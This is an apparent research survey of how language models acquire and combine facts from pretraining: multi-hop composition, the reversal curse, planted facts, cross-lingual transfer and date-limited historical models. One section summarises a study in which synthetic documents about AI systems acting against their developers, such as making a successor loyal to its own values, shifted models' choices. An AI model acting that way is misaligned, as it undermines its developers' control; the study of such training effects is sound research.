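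In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, because fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, four other attributes, one friend and one enemy. Every biography appeared in five wordings, with the details in different orders. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on hundreds of passes over these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions. It reached about 97% accuracy on single facts but 1% on two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better.

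The researchers then added combined facts to the pretraining text for half of the people. They fine-tuned the model on two-hop questions about three quarters of this half and tested it on the remaining quarter, where accuracy reached 0.76 in the best of nine versions. For the other half of the people, whose combined facts never appeared in the pretraining text, accuracy stayed between 0.01 and 0.02 in every version.

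The model may have reached 0.76 by recalling answers rather than combining facts, because the sentences that helped, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", state the answer to the two-hop question. When the added sentences also named the friend, accuracy was only 0.02, probably because the model could then predict Ashford from the friend's name without connecting it with Marcus. Three-hop accuracy was also close to zero for everyone, so the model hadn't learned a general method for chaining facts. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the additions produced associations about particular people.

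### What the second step requires

These failures partly resemble a result from a simpler setting. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data contained every individual fact, along with two-hop facts built from only some of them. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second step of a combination in training, even if the first fact had not appeared in any combination. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the model never learned to use it in a chain.

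Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the model learns single facts: its lower layers compute the answer, and its upper layers only output it. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the linking entity, so the upper layers must look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that training has presented in combined form. When the researchers ran the same layers twice, the model could also use the other facts as a second step.

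This fits the experiments with invented people. In the Scala example, the second fact is real, and many sentences on the web refer to a programming language indirectly before mentioning its creator. By contrast, Hay's birthplace had never been used as a second step, and neither had any fact about the people whom Karmim and colleagues kept out of combined sentences.

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) study how a model acquires such abilities. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B on new facts, such as that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and found that it could complete a sentence about the language spoken in John Doe's city. They traced this ability to three groups of components, which they collectively call extractive structures. One group stores the new fact, an upstream group turns the prompt into a suitable query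 for it, and a downstream group converts "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

The layer that stores a fact determines how the model can use it. When the researchers froze the first 24 of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning, it still learned the new facts but could no longer use them as the first step of an inference. When they froze the last eight, it could no longer use new facts as the second step. Normal fine-tuning stored each fact in both sets of layers.

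They hypothesise that extractive structures form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose it has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that the people in his city speak Japanese. It can memorise the new statement or learn to derive it from the stored fact, but it can't learn the derivation if the consequence comes first, because the fact isn't stored yet.

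To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned a random animal to each city. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" and Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger". They continued the model's pretraining on both kinds of sentence in different orders, then trained it on only the "dax" sentences for new names. Models that had seen the "dax" sentences before the "wug" sentences, or mixed together with them, could infer the animals for the new names. A model that had seen all the "wug" sentences first did much worse, although it had learned the training sentences equally well. It could still make these inferences to a small extent, and the researchers could not explain why.

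They also isolated the change in weights from learning the consequences and added it to a copy of the model trained on different facts about the same people. The copy then mostly gave the consequences of its own facts. The average rank of the right answer, where 0 is the top, improved from 9.13 to 1.13. This is good evidence that the model had learned a reusable procedure as well as some particular answers.

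This procedure worked for new names, while Karmim and colleagues saw no transfer to new people, perhaps because the cities and their animals stayed the same. The model had already been trained on the second step with other names. One of Feng and colleagues' results fits this explanation less well. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model could often name him as the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, although the new fact was the second step. The correct answer's average rank was 1.8, compared with 9.5 before fine-tuning. Perhaps it was enough that Tokyo had often appeared in this role on the web with other mayors.

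### Facts that a model can state but not use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers an explanation for models' failures to combine a new fact with one they already know. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model will name Japan when asked for her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it often names that of her old country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly. With their original knowledge, the same models answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly.

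According to Shi, fine-tuning stores "Japan" as a word to output, near the last layers. To find the head of state, the model has to use its activations at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of", and it starts using them in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, those activations still mostly resembled the old country. Shi replaced them with the original model's activations for "This is about Japan". This change alone raised one model's accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 54%. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one did not help.

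Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the activations for the phrase towards the model's own activations for "Japan". Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the models' original knowledge. On Balesni and colleagues' test combining invented and real facts, Llama 3 8B improved from 17% to 49%. The most it could score was 67%, given the real facts it knew. Balesni and colleagues had tried extra loss terms on the fully invented chains without success, but those terms pulled the activations towards the output word or its input embedding.

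The experiment supports a distinction that Mehri and Schütze also draw, between facts a model can only recall and facts it can build on. It doesn't explain why two invented facts fail to combine, because the model had not learned about Hay before fine-tuning and may have no suitable representation of her to read. Pretraining also leaves some facts in a form that the model can state but not fully use. When Shi used the method to rewrite facts that a model had already learned, without adding any information, the model's accuracy on some chains rose from 75% to 89%.

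### The reversal curse

Models can fail to draw even a one-step conclusion. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to give A when asked about B, a failure called the reversal curse. Grosse and colleagues found signs of it in pretrained models when they used influence functions to study an invented sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". The sentence had some influence on a question that gave the office and asked for the name. But it had just as much influence when the office was deleted from it, so the model had apparently learned nothing about the relation between the name and the office. Balesni and colleagues note that other experiments found the same failure after fine-tuning and after pretraining on synthetic text.

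A chain of two facts has the same weakness at each step, because the model must have stored both facts in the direction the question needs. Important facts appear on the web in both directions, but the few pages about an obscure village may give each fact in only one direction.

### Why natural facts combine more easily

Larger and newer models are better at combining real-world facts, but scale can't explain why the same model combines some facts and not others. GPT-4o answered more than 80% of the questions in which a country linked the two facts, but did no better than chance with pairs of invented facts.

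Scale does seem to matter for the combining step itself. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Even with both facts in the prompt, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, which is the same size but had much more training, could sometimes combine facts in its prompt, so the number of parameters is only part of the explanation.

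Natural facts also appear in many wordings. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper in the same series, shows that varied wording matters for single facts. A model memorised invented biographies almost perfectly but could not answer any questions about people left out of its fine-tuning, even though it had seen each biography 1,350 times. Varying the biographies during pretraining fixed this. But Karmim and colleagues used five wordings of each biography and Balesni and colleagues used 30 of each fact, and their models still didn't combine the facts. Varied wording seems to let a model answer questions about a fact without letting it use that fact as the second step of a chain.

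Most of these results fit the explanation that web text already contains many facts in combined form. An article about a university may mention "the country's president" without repeating the country's name, which gives a model practice in using facts about that country as a second step. This could explain why countries work so well as links, and why models can combine an invented first fact with a real second one. Yang and colleagues excluded documents that contain both the starting name and the answer, but this doesn't remove such practice, because it can come from documents about other universities.

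Nobody has tested this directly on natural text. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear near each other in long web documents could replace the combined sentences they added. With an open corpus, researchers could count how often the text refers to each country, city or person only by description, then check whether that count predicts how well a model uses facts about that place or person in the second step of a chain. If it does, a model should use facts about the village better at the start of a chain than in the middle. Hardly any pages would refer to the village only by description, but many would refer to its region that way, so a model that had stored which region the village is in could still use much of what it knew about that region.

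## Planting facts in a pretraining corpus

A planted fact is a fact that researchers invent and insert into a training corpus a known number of times. They write documents about, say, a spice that doesn't exist, scatter them through ordinary web text, and train a model on the mixture from scratch. Then they question the model about facts that they inserted often, rarely or never. Because the facts are invented, no other document contains them, so any difference in the model's answers between these groups comes from the planted documents.

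How well a model memorises planted text depends on the number of insertions, the size of the corpus and the timing. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies, book passages, conversations and test questions in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, inserting each text 0 to 256 times. The planted text totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Models memorised the same texts less well when they were inserted the same number of times in a 500-billion-token corpus. A model that received the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one that received them only in the last quarter remembered more than usual.

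### Facts planted in one language and tested in another

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used planted facts to test whether training on a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts per language in styles such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. Each text stated or implied the fact in about 20 tokens. The researchers also prepared five four-option multiple-choice questions per fact and kept them out of the training data.

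They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of exposure counts in the two languages. A fact could appear 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, so the facts in one group might appear 20 times in English and 1,000 times in Arabic. The rest of the corpus was web text, half in each language. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on about 7.2 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model on about 140 billion.

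To compare the value of the two kinds of exposure, they fitted a linear regression to the results. For a given fact, let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of exposures in languages $A$ and $B$, and let $y_A$ be the model's accuracy on questions in language $A$. The regression finds the values of $c$, $b_A$ and $b_B$ that best fit the first formula, and the second gives the score:

$$y_A \approx c + b_A n_A + b_B n_B, \qquad \text{score}(B \to A) = 100 \times \frac{b_B}{b_A}.$$

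The coefficient $b_A$ is the accuracy gained from one more exposure in the language of the question, and $b_B$ is the gain from one more exposure in the other language. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio $b_B/b_A$. It is 100% if the language of the document makes no difference and 0% if documents in the other language don't help.

For English questions in the smaller English–Arabic model, $b_A$ was $4.90 \times 10^{-4}$ and $b_B$ was $3.12 \times 10^{-6}$. According to the regression, 1,000 English documents raise accuracy by 49 percentage points, and 1,000 Arabic documents raise it by 0.3. The score is $100 \times 3.12 \times 10^{-6} / (4.90 \times 10^{-4})$, or 0.64%, so about 157 Arabic documents would raise accuracy as much as one English document.

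Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the transfer was too small to distinguish from zero. An English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9%. The 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model scored 5.9%, but this apparent improvement with scale depends on fitting a straight line to accuracy, which climbs steeply over the first few hundred exposures and levels off at around 1,000. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve instead, the smaller model scored 0.15% and the larger one 0.09%, so under either fit very little of what the models learned in one language transferred to the other. The researchers prefer the straight line, although it fits less well, because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another.

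### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and much else. To isolate the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. They doubled the 65,536-token vocabulary to give every token a twin. If "dog" was token 500 in one copy, it was token 66,036 in the other. Half of the training text used the original tokens and half used the twins, and no document mixed the two.

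The smaller model scored −2.6% and the larger one −1.5%. Negative scores this small are noise, so neither model showed any transfer. Using the same web text for both copies made no difference, with a score of −0.1%. The model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, show that it had in effect learned English twice. Each copy had much the same internal arrangement, and a single linear map could bring many twins fairly close together, but without that map twins were no more alike than random pairs.

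The researchers then forced each pair of twins to share part of their embeddings. The score was 8.6% when twins shared 20% of the numbers in their embeddings, 82.7% when they shared 50%, and 95.8% when they shared 90%. The researchers also started each pair with identical embeddings and let training change them freely. This gave 78.6%, so training partly undid the match.

The researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a large dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". This word-by-word translation raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one. The English–Russian score rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shared tokens alone were not enough. The Arabic score was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when Arabic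 words were spelled in Latin letters.

The paired confidence interval for the smaller English–Arabic model's improvement excludes zero, but the size of the improvement depends on which regression curve is used. With the logarithmic curve, word-wise translation raised that model's score only from 0.15% to 0.49%.

### A large saving that gradient descent missed

The correspondence between the two sets of tokens is a hidden variable that affects every document in the second copy of English, though no document states it. Finding it would have been far more valuable than finding the village. Specifying how the 65,536 tokens in one set pair with those in the other takes $\log_2(65{,}536!)$, or about 950,000 bits. If knowing the pairs let a learner pool its knowledge of the two copies and save just 0.01 bits per token, it would save 72 million bits over 7.2 billion tokens, about 75 times the number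 needed to specify the pairs.

An assumed saving of 0.01 bits is probably cautious. In the English–Arabic experiment, word-by-word translation reduced the smaller model's loss on English text by about 0.06 bits per token, even though English and Arabic correspond much less exactly than two copies of English.

This makes the result an unusually clear example of a model failing to discover that two bodies of text share one structure. The evidence was plentiful and consistent, and the researchers knew the right answer exactly. An ideal learner of the kind described by the code-length calculation would have found the shared structure, but gradient descent did not, even with 7 billion parameters. A large potential reduction in code length therefore doesn't guarantee that pretraining will find the variable that makes it possible.

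But the failure may not extend to hidden variables within one language, because documents in the same language share nearly all of their tokens. All the English pages about the village use the same tokens for its name, for kilometres and for nearby towns. Gaber and colleagues found that the score rose sharply, to 43.1%, when the two copies of English shared only the most common 0.5% of their tokens, which made up 29% of the running text.

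In the earlier company example, the model already associates each city with certain kinds of text, so every document pushes it towards the cities that fit. But a model with two separate vocabularies starts with no associations between them, so until it has matched some tokens, a document in one copy may give it no reason to prefer one pairing to another. Each document also stated or clearly implied the planted facts, so the models never had to combine weak clues, and the experiment measures whether knowledge transfers between languages.

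The result does matter for a village whose pages use more than one script. A model may hardly combine the bus timetable in Russian with the cyclist's blog in English. This experiment had no parallel documents, whereas real web text contains some translations that could connect the languages. Mixing the two copies of English within documents raised their score to 71.8%, but mixing English and Arabic words the same way gave a score of at most 2.2%.

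### A disposition learned from the mix of documents

A corpus can also shape a model's general tendencies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether descriptions of AI systems in the training data affect how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents. The data came in four versions:

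- *Unfiltered* data contained the usual amount of discussion of AI.
- *Filtered* data had most of this discussion removed. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.
- *Misalignment* data consisted of the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
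- *Alignment* data instead added about 1% of documents in which AI systems behave as intended.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the official specification or to the model's own values. Articles and similar sources were the basis for 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like the ones in those questions. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

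| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The misalignment documents raised the score to about 50%, which is what choosing at random would give, and only on questions similar to the documents. The alignment documents had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on the alignment documents.

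These documents explicitly described an AI in a situation similar to the one in an article question, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative, so the model did not have to infer how the AIs behaved. There were on average about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question. No document stated how this model should behave or how often AIs in the corpus behaved well. The results suggest that the model's answers followed the overall mix of behavior in the corpus, which is closer to learning a frequency than to working out the village's position from clues.

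Of the four models, only the filtered one was used to test the effect of natural text without synthetic documents. Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and by 18 on the textbook questions. But much of that discussion describes AI behaviour openly, and Tice and colleagues note that the filtered model had probably learned little about the considerations behind a harmful choice. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

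### Editing documents that are already there

Researchers can also change existing documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) take a saved checkpoint of a partly trained model, edit or replace some of the documents that came next in its training, and train it again over that stretch. Any difference from the original run comes from the edits, apart from a small random variation that they saw even when they repeated a run exactly. This method takes much less compute than a full training run, and it uses natural text.

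They applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, looking at facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They first replaced the 0.5% to 4.7% of documents in the preceding stretch of training that contained both names in a fact. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would be if the model always gave the most common answer. When they replaced every document that contained either name, 17% to 44% of the total, the models no longer learned the facts.

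Documents that mention only one of the names therefore seem to contribute something. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may have linked the names through chains of facts across documents or retained something from documents seen earlier in training, but their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Removing every mention of Paris also gives the model less practice using the word in general.

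Another of their experiments came closer to editing implicit evidence, by swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned certain professions. Few such documents would say what share of developers are men, but the pronouns carry that information. After retraining, the models relied less on gender stereotypes when deciding which of two people a pronoun referred to. This is causal evidence that models learn an unstated frequency from many separate mentions. However, the evidence was always a pronoun in the same document as a profession, so the models could have learned the frequency from simple co-occurrence.

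Editing the village's bus timetable in this way might have little effect, because the model could have learned the original journey time from earlier text, and the other clues would still indicate the village's original position.

### Planted clues without the answer

A few experiments have come close to planting only implicit evidence. In one, Sobotka and colleagues mixed invented categories into continued pretraining. In another, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) inserted sentences with invented words into 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small model from scratch. For example, a sentence might say that someone with an invented name "judges her work". They then tested whether the model preferred "herself" to "himself" after that name.

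Oba and colleagues tested seven grammatical patterns of this kind with up to 100 exposures. The model learned about half of the patterns when the planted sentence had the same structure as the test sentence but different words, and failed on most of them when the structure differed too. For one pattern, the model did worse with more exposure, probably because it learned a misleading rule about which words come last in a sentence.

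The corpus had only 16 million words, so a larger model trained on more text might do much better. Research that removes evidence from a corpus has been more encouraging. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), in which Patil, Jumelet and colleagues conclude that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

The closest match in a large corpus is Wei and colleagues' experiment with conversations. They took chats from an existing dataset in which two people each played an assigned character, gave one speaker in each chat a random username, and planted the chats without the character descriptions. When the models had to pick the description that matched a username from ten options, they did little better than guessing. When given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats it had seen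 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

So the model could sometimes connect a person with a description it had never seen. But the evidence about each username seems to have come from one chat, repeated word for word. The model could have memorised that chat and compared it with the description when asked, without combining separate documents or inferring what the character was like during training.

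### A test with scattered implicit evidence only

No published experiment seems to have trained a model from scratch on a general corpus with planted clues about many hidden variables, where the clues about each variable are spread over different documents and the answers are left out. Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could invent several hundred villages and randomly assign each a hidden variable, its region, from a list of ten real ones. No document would name the village's region, but each would contain a clue that fits five of the ten. One document might mention a storm that struck five regions, and another might mention a crop that grows in a different set of five.

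With one such document, the best guess is right 20% of the time. With ten independent clues, each wrong region has a $(4/9)^{10}$ chance of fitting them all, so the chance that at least one wrong region fits all ten is about 0.3%. An ideal reader would need no more than about ten documents, while a model might need hundreds.

The experiment would compare four groups of villages:

- *Implicit evidence.* The documents contain only the clues.
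- *Explicit evidence.* The documents name the region, to test whether the model can learn and use a stated fact at the same level of exposure.
- *No evidence.* The documents mention the village but contain no clue, to reveal whether the model can guess the region from the name or the style of writing.
- *Inconsistent evidence.* Each document contains a clue, but the researchers choose its five regions at random, so the clues favour no region in particular. Accuracy means little here. Instead, researchers would check whether the model's answers to different questions still agree on one region. If they agree as often as with implicit evidence, the model may be relying on one remembered document.

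Putting all four groups in one training run would save money, and Wei and colleagues found that the different kinds of text they planted barely interfered with one another. But contradictory clues could teach a model to ignore clues in general. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of the training data supported than from sources it contradicted. The inconsistent group would therefore be safer in its own run.

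The test questions should differ in kind from the clues, as they did in Locations. They could ask which river is closest or which dish the villagers eat, with one option for each region, and the model being tested would answer without writing out its reasoning. Researchers should choose the villages' names before assigning the regions. If a language model writes the documents, researchers should give it the clue but not the region, because otherwise even its spelling might reveal the answer.

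### How large the experiment would have to be

Suppose the model answers correctly for 15% of the villages, when guessing would give 10%. The number of villages needed to detect this difference is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85}}{0.15 - 0.10}\right)^2 \approx 315.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Asking more questions about each village would reduce noise but would not replace adding more villages, because all the answers about one village depend on the same hidden region.

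At 1,000 documents per village and 200 tokens per document, 315 villages require 63 million tokens. That is about 0.06% of a 100-billion-token training run, and less than Wei and colleagues planted without harming their models' general performance. Each group would need about 690 villages if the implicit group's accuracy were compared with the no-evidence group's measured accuracy instead of an assumed 10%.

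Accuracy of 15% would show that the model had learned something from the clues, but not that it had combined them, since remembering one document is enough to reach 20%. Evidence of combining clues requires accuracy above 20%. Detecting 25% against 20% with the same test takes about 530 villages, or 106 million tokens at 1,000 documents per village. The researchers could also design weaker clues, which would lower the accuracy possible from one document, but the model would probably need to see more of them.

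Four more groups of 315 villages, with 10, 30, 100 and 300 documents per village, would show how accuracy grows with exposure and would need only 28 million tokens in total. The explicit group could use the same document counts. If the model needed 20 documents to learn a stated region and 1,000 to infer an unstated one, that ratio would be more informative than a single success or failure.

Even the smallest group would make up a larger share of the training data than documents about an obscure place do in a web corpus. Its ten documents of 200 tokens each would be one token in 50 million of a 100-billion-token run, compared with one in five billion for the company's 20 documents in the earlier example. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise the same documents less well when the corpus is larger, so success with ten documents would not show that a model trained on trillions of tokens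 could infer the company's location.

To help determine when the inference happens, researchers could plant all the clues in the first half of training and then test the model at regular intervals. If the model can no longer recall the storm or the crop but can still name the right river, it probably stored the region separately from those clues during training. This would not be conclusive, because the model might retain traces of the clues that are too weak to recall but strong enough to combine.

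Training the models is the main expense. Gaber and colleagues used 12,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours for each 7-billion-parameter run, and Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 for each of theirs. Gaber and colleagues needed only 24 GPU-hours for a 360-million-parameter run, so researchers could test the documents and questions on a small model first and repeat the run several times to measure random variation. A failure at that size would be weak evidence about larger models, particularly if the small model had not learned enough about the ten regions to use the clues.

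## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

Researchers can use a real fact that nobody had established when the training text was written, instead of inventing a village, and they already know the right answer. A model trained only on text from before 1931 can't have read about a discovery published in 1935. If it still assigns the discovery a higher probability than the alternatives, something in the earlier text must have favored it. Such date-limited models (also called vintage or historical language models) learn from natural evidence scattered through other writing of the period.

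A model without knowledge from after 1930 has to be trained from scratch on earlier text, because telling a modern model to ignore everything later doesn't work as well. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect.

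Text from before the cutoff date may already state a discovery that became widely known only later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but most biologists overlooked them until 1900. A model trained on German scientific journals up to 1899 could repeat the laws from his paper without inferring them.

Tests of date-limited models have used both hidden variables and future events as targets. A hidden variable must already affect what the documents say. For example, lack of vitamin C caused scurvy, and so affected what ships' surgeons wrote about lemons and salt meat long before chemists identified the vitamin in 1932. The result of the 1936 presidential election had no effect on anything written in 1930, so a model trained only on text up to that year that names the winner is forecasting, which is a different ability from inferring a hidden variable.

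### Discoveries already implicit in the literature

The idea is older than language models. Don Swanson, an information scientist, described an example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and clumping platelets. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil, which none of the papers had done, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. This kind of work became known as literature-based discovery. Swanson's example resembles a two-hop question with blood viscosity as the link, except that he combined the findings by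 reading the papers.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) automated a version of it in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature*. They trained static word vectors on about 3.3 million abstracts and ranked compounds by how closely their vectors aligned with the vector for "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. A compound that no abstract had yet discussed as a thermoelectric could still rank highly if its abstracts used the same words about crystal structure, band gaps or solar cells as the abstracts on known thermoelectrics.

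To test the rankings, they made 18 versions of the corpus, each ending in a different year between 2001 and 2018. They trained new vectors on each version and took the 50 highest-ranked compounds that were still unstudied as thermoelectrics. On average, a compound from the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied one to appear in a study of thermoelectrics within five years. It was three times as likely as a randomly chosen compound with a calculated band gap above zero, which is a fairer comparison because good thermoelectrics are usually semiconductors. One of the top five compounds in the ranking from the late 2000s was CuGaTe₂, which researchers reported as an excellent thermoelectric in 2012.

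This is probably the best evidence from a dated corpus that training on scattered text can capture something no document states. A compound's suitability as a thermoelectric affects what people write about it, abstracts have reliable dates, and the test covers many compounds. Karkada and colleagues similarly recovered the order of the months after deleting the direct evidence. Both results show that a summary of word counts can be enough to capture an unstated fact.

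But the main outcome was whether researchers studied a compound, and researchers read the same literature. They may have picked compounds that resembled known thermoelectrics, so the vectors would have partly predicted their choices. The method also ranks compounds by similarity to a single word, so it doesn't show that the vectors could help answer a new kind of question. Finally, a language model can learn more complicated relations than word vectors can, but it could also fail to learn rare ones among trillions of unrelated tokens.

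### Talkie's surprise at the future

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, applied the date limit to a much larger network. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They planned to follow it with a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so the successor had apparently not yet appeared.

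In an early test, the team measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature were under the model. They divided the model's loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes, which makes models with different token vocabularies comparable. Average improbability rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

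That is what one would expect from a model with little knowledge of later decades, but it says almost nothing about hidden variables. The events are forecasting targets, and the measure mixes what happened with how the description puts it. A sentence about a satellite or a television network will surprise a model trained on text from 1930 whether or not the model could have foreseen the event. A better test for the present question would compare a true statement with false ones in the same vocabulary:

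$$\Delta = \log_2 p_\theta(\text{true}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log_2 p_\theta(\text{false}_j).$$

Researchers could compute this for many facts that were already true in 1930 but were established only later, such as which vitamin a food contains. A positive average would suggest that the earlier text favoured the true statements, provided that a search of the corpus didn't find them stated there.

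Levine and colleagues also asked date-limited models to write short Python programs, a task that no text from before 1931 describes. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded text by shifting its letters, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is generalisation well outside the training data, but the model had seen examples of Python in the prompt, and nothing suggests that it had inferred anything about programming from its corpus.

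### Later text in an early corpus

When asked who was president in 1936 and which important laws he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three pieces of New Deal legislation. No one in 1930 could have worked out that there would be an Agricultural Adjustment Act, though the model could have predicted Roosevelt's presidency, since he was governor of New York, had just won re-election easily, and was a likely candidate. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering. Talkie may have learned about the laws from a few stray passages, because it got several details wrong, including the date of that act, which it placed in 1935 although Congress passed it in 1933. Talkie also has some knowledge of the Second World War, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that it can sometimes answer questions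 about the 1950s.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to control leakage more strictly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details that digitisation had left in the text, and built a new token vocabulary from the historical text alone.

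They tested several models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around each historical model's cutoff but stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary modern model. They also tested the models' knowledge more directly by giving each one a description of an event and asking it to explain what happened and in what year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, graded the answers to 1,744 of these questions by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed standard did not require the year.

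By the relaxed standard, the conversational version of talkie answered 53.3% of the questions about events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those about later events (about nine out of 1,025). One version of TypewriterLM answered 20.3% and 0.6%, respectively. By the strict standard, no model scored above 0.1% on later events.

These rates are low, but the test detects leaked text only if the model can recall it. Before any instruction tuning, TypewriterLM met the strict standard for 0.9% of the events before its cutoff, although its training data must have included many accounts of these famous events. Leaked passages could be just as hard to recall and still affect how probable the model rates a claim. In the translation experiment by Briakou and colleagues, half a per cent of the training examples accounted for much of a small model's ability to translate.

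The benchmark also counts every correct answer about a later event as leakage, so it doesn't separate leaked answers from those the model inferred. The relaxed standard makes them harder to separate, because a model might add a correct detail by elaborating sensibly on the description. Luo and colleagues did trace two answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated journal volumes. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from the 1960s passed the filter as part of series that started before 1913. A corpus search like this can prove that an answer leaked, but it can't rule out leakage when it finds no source.

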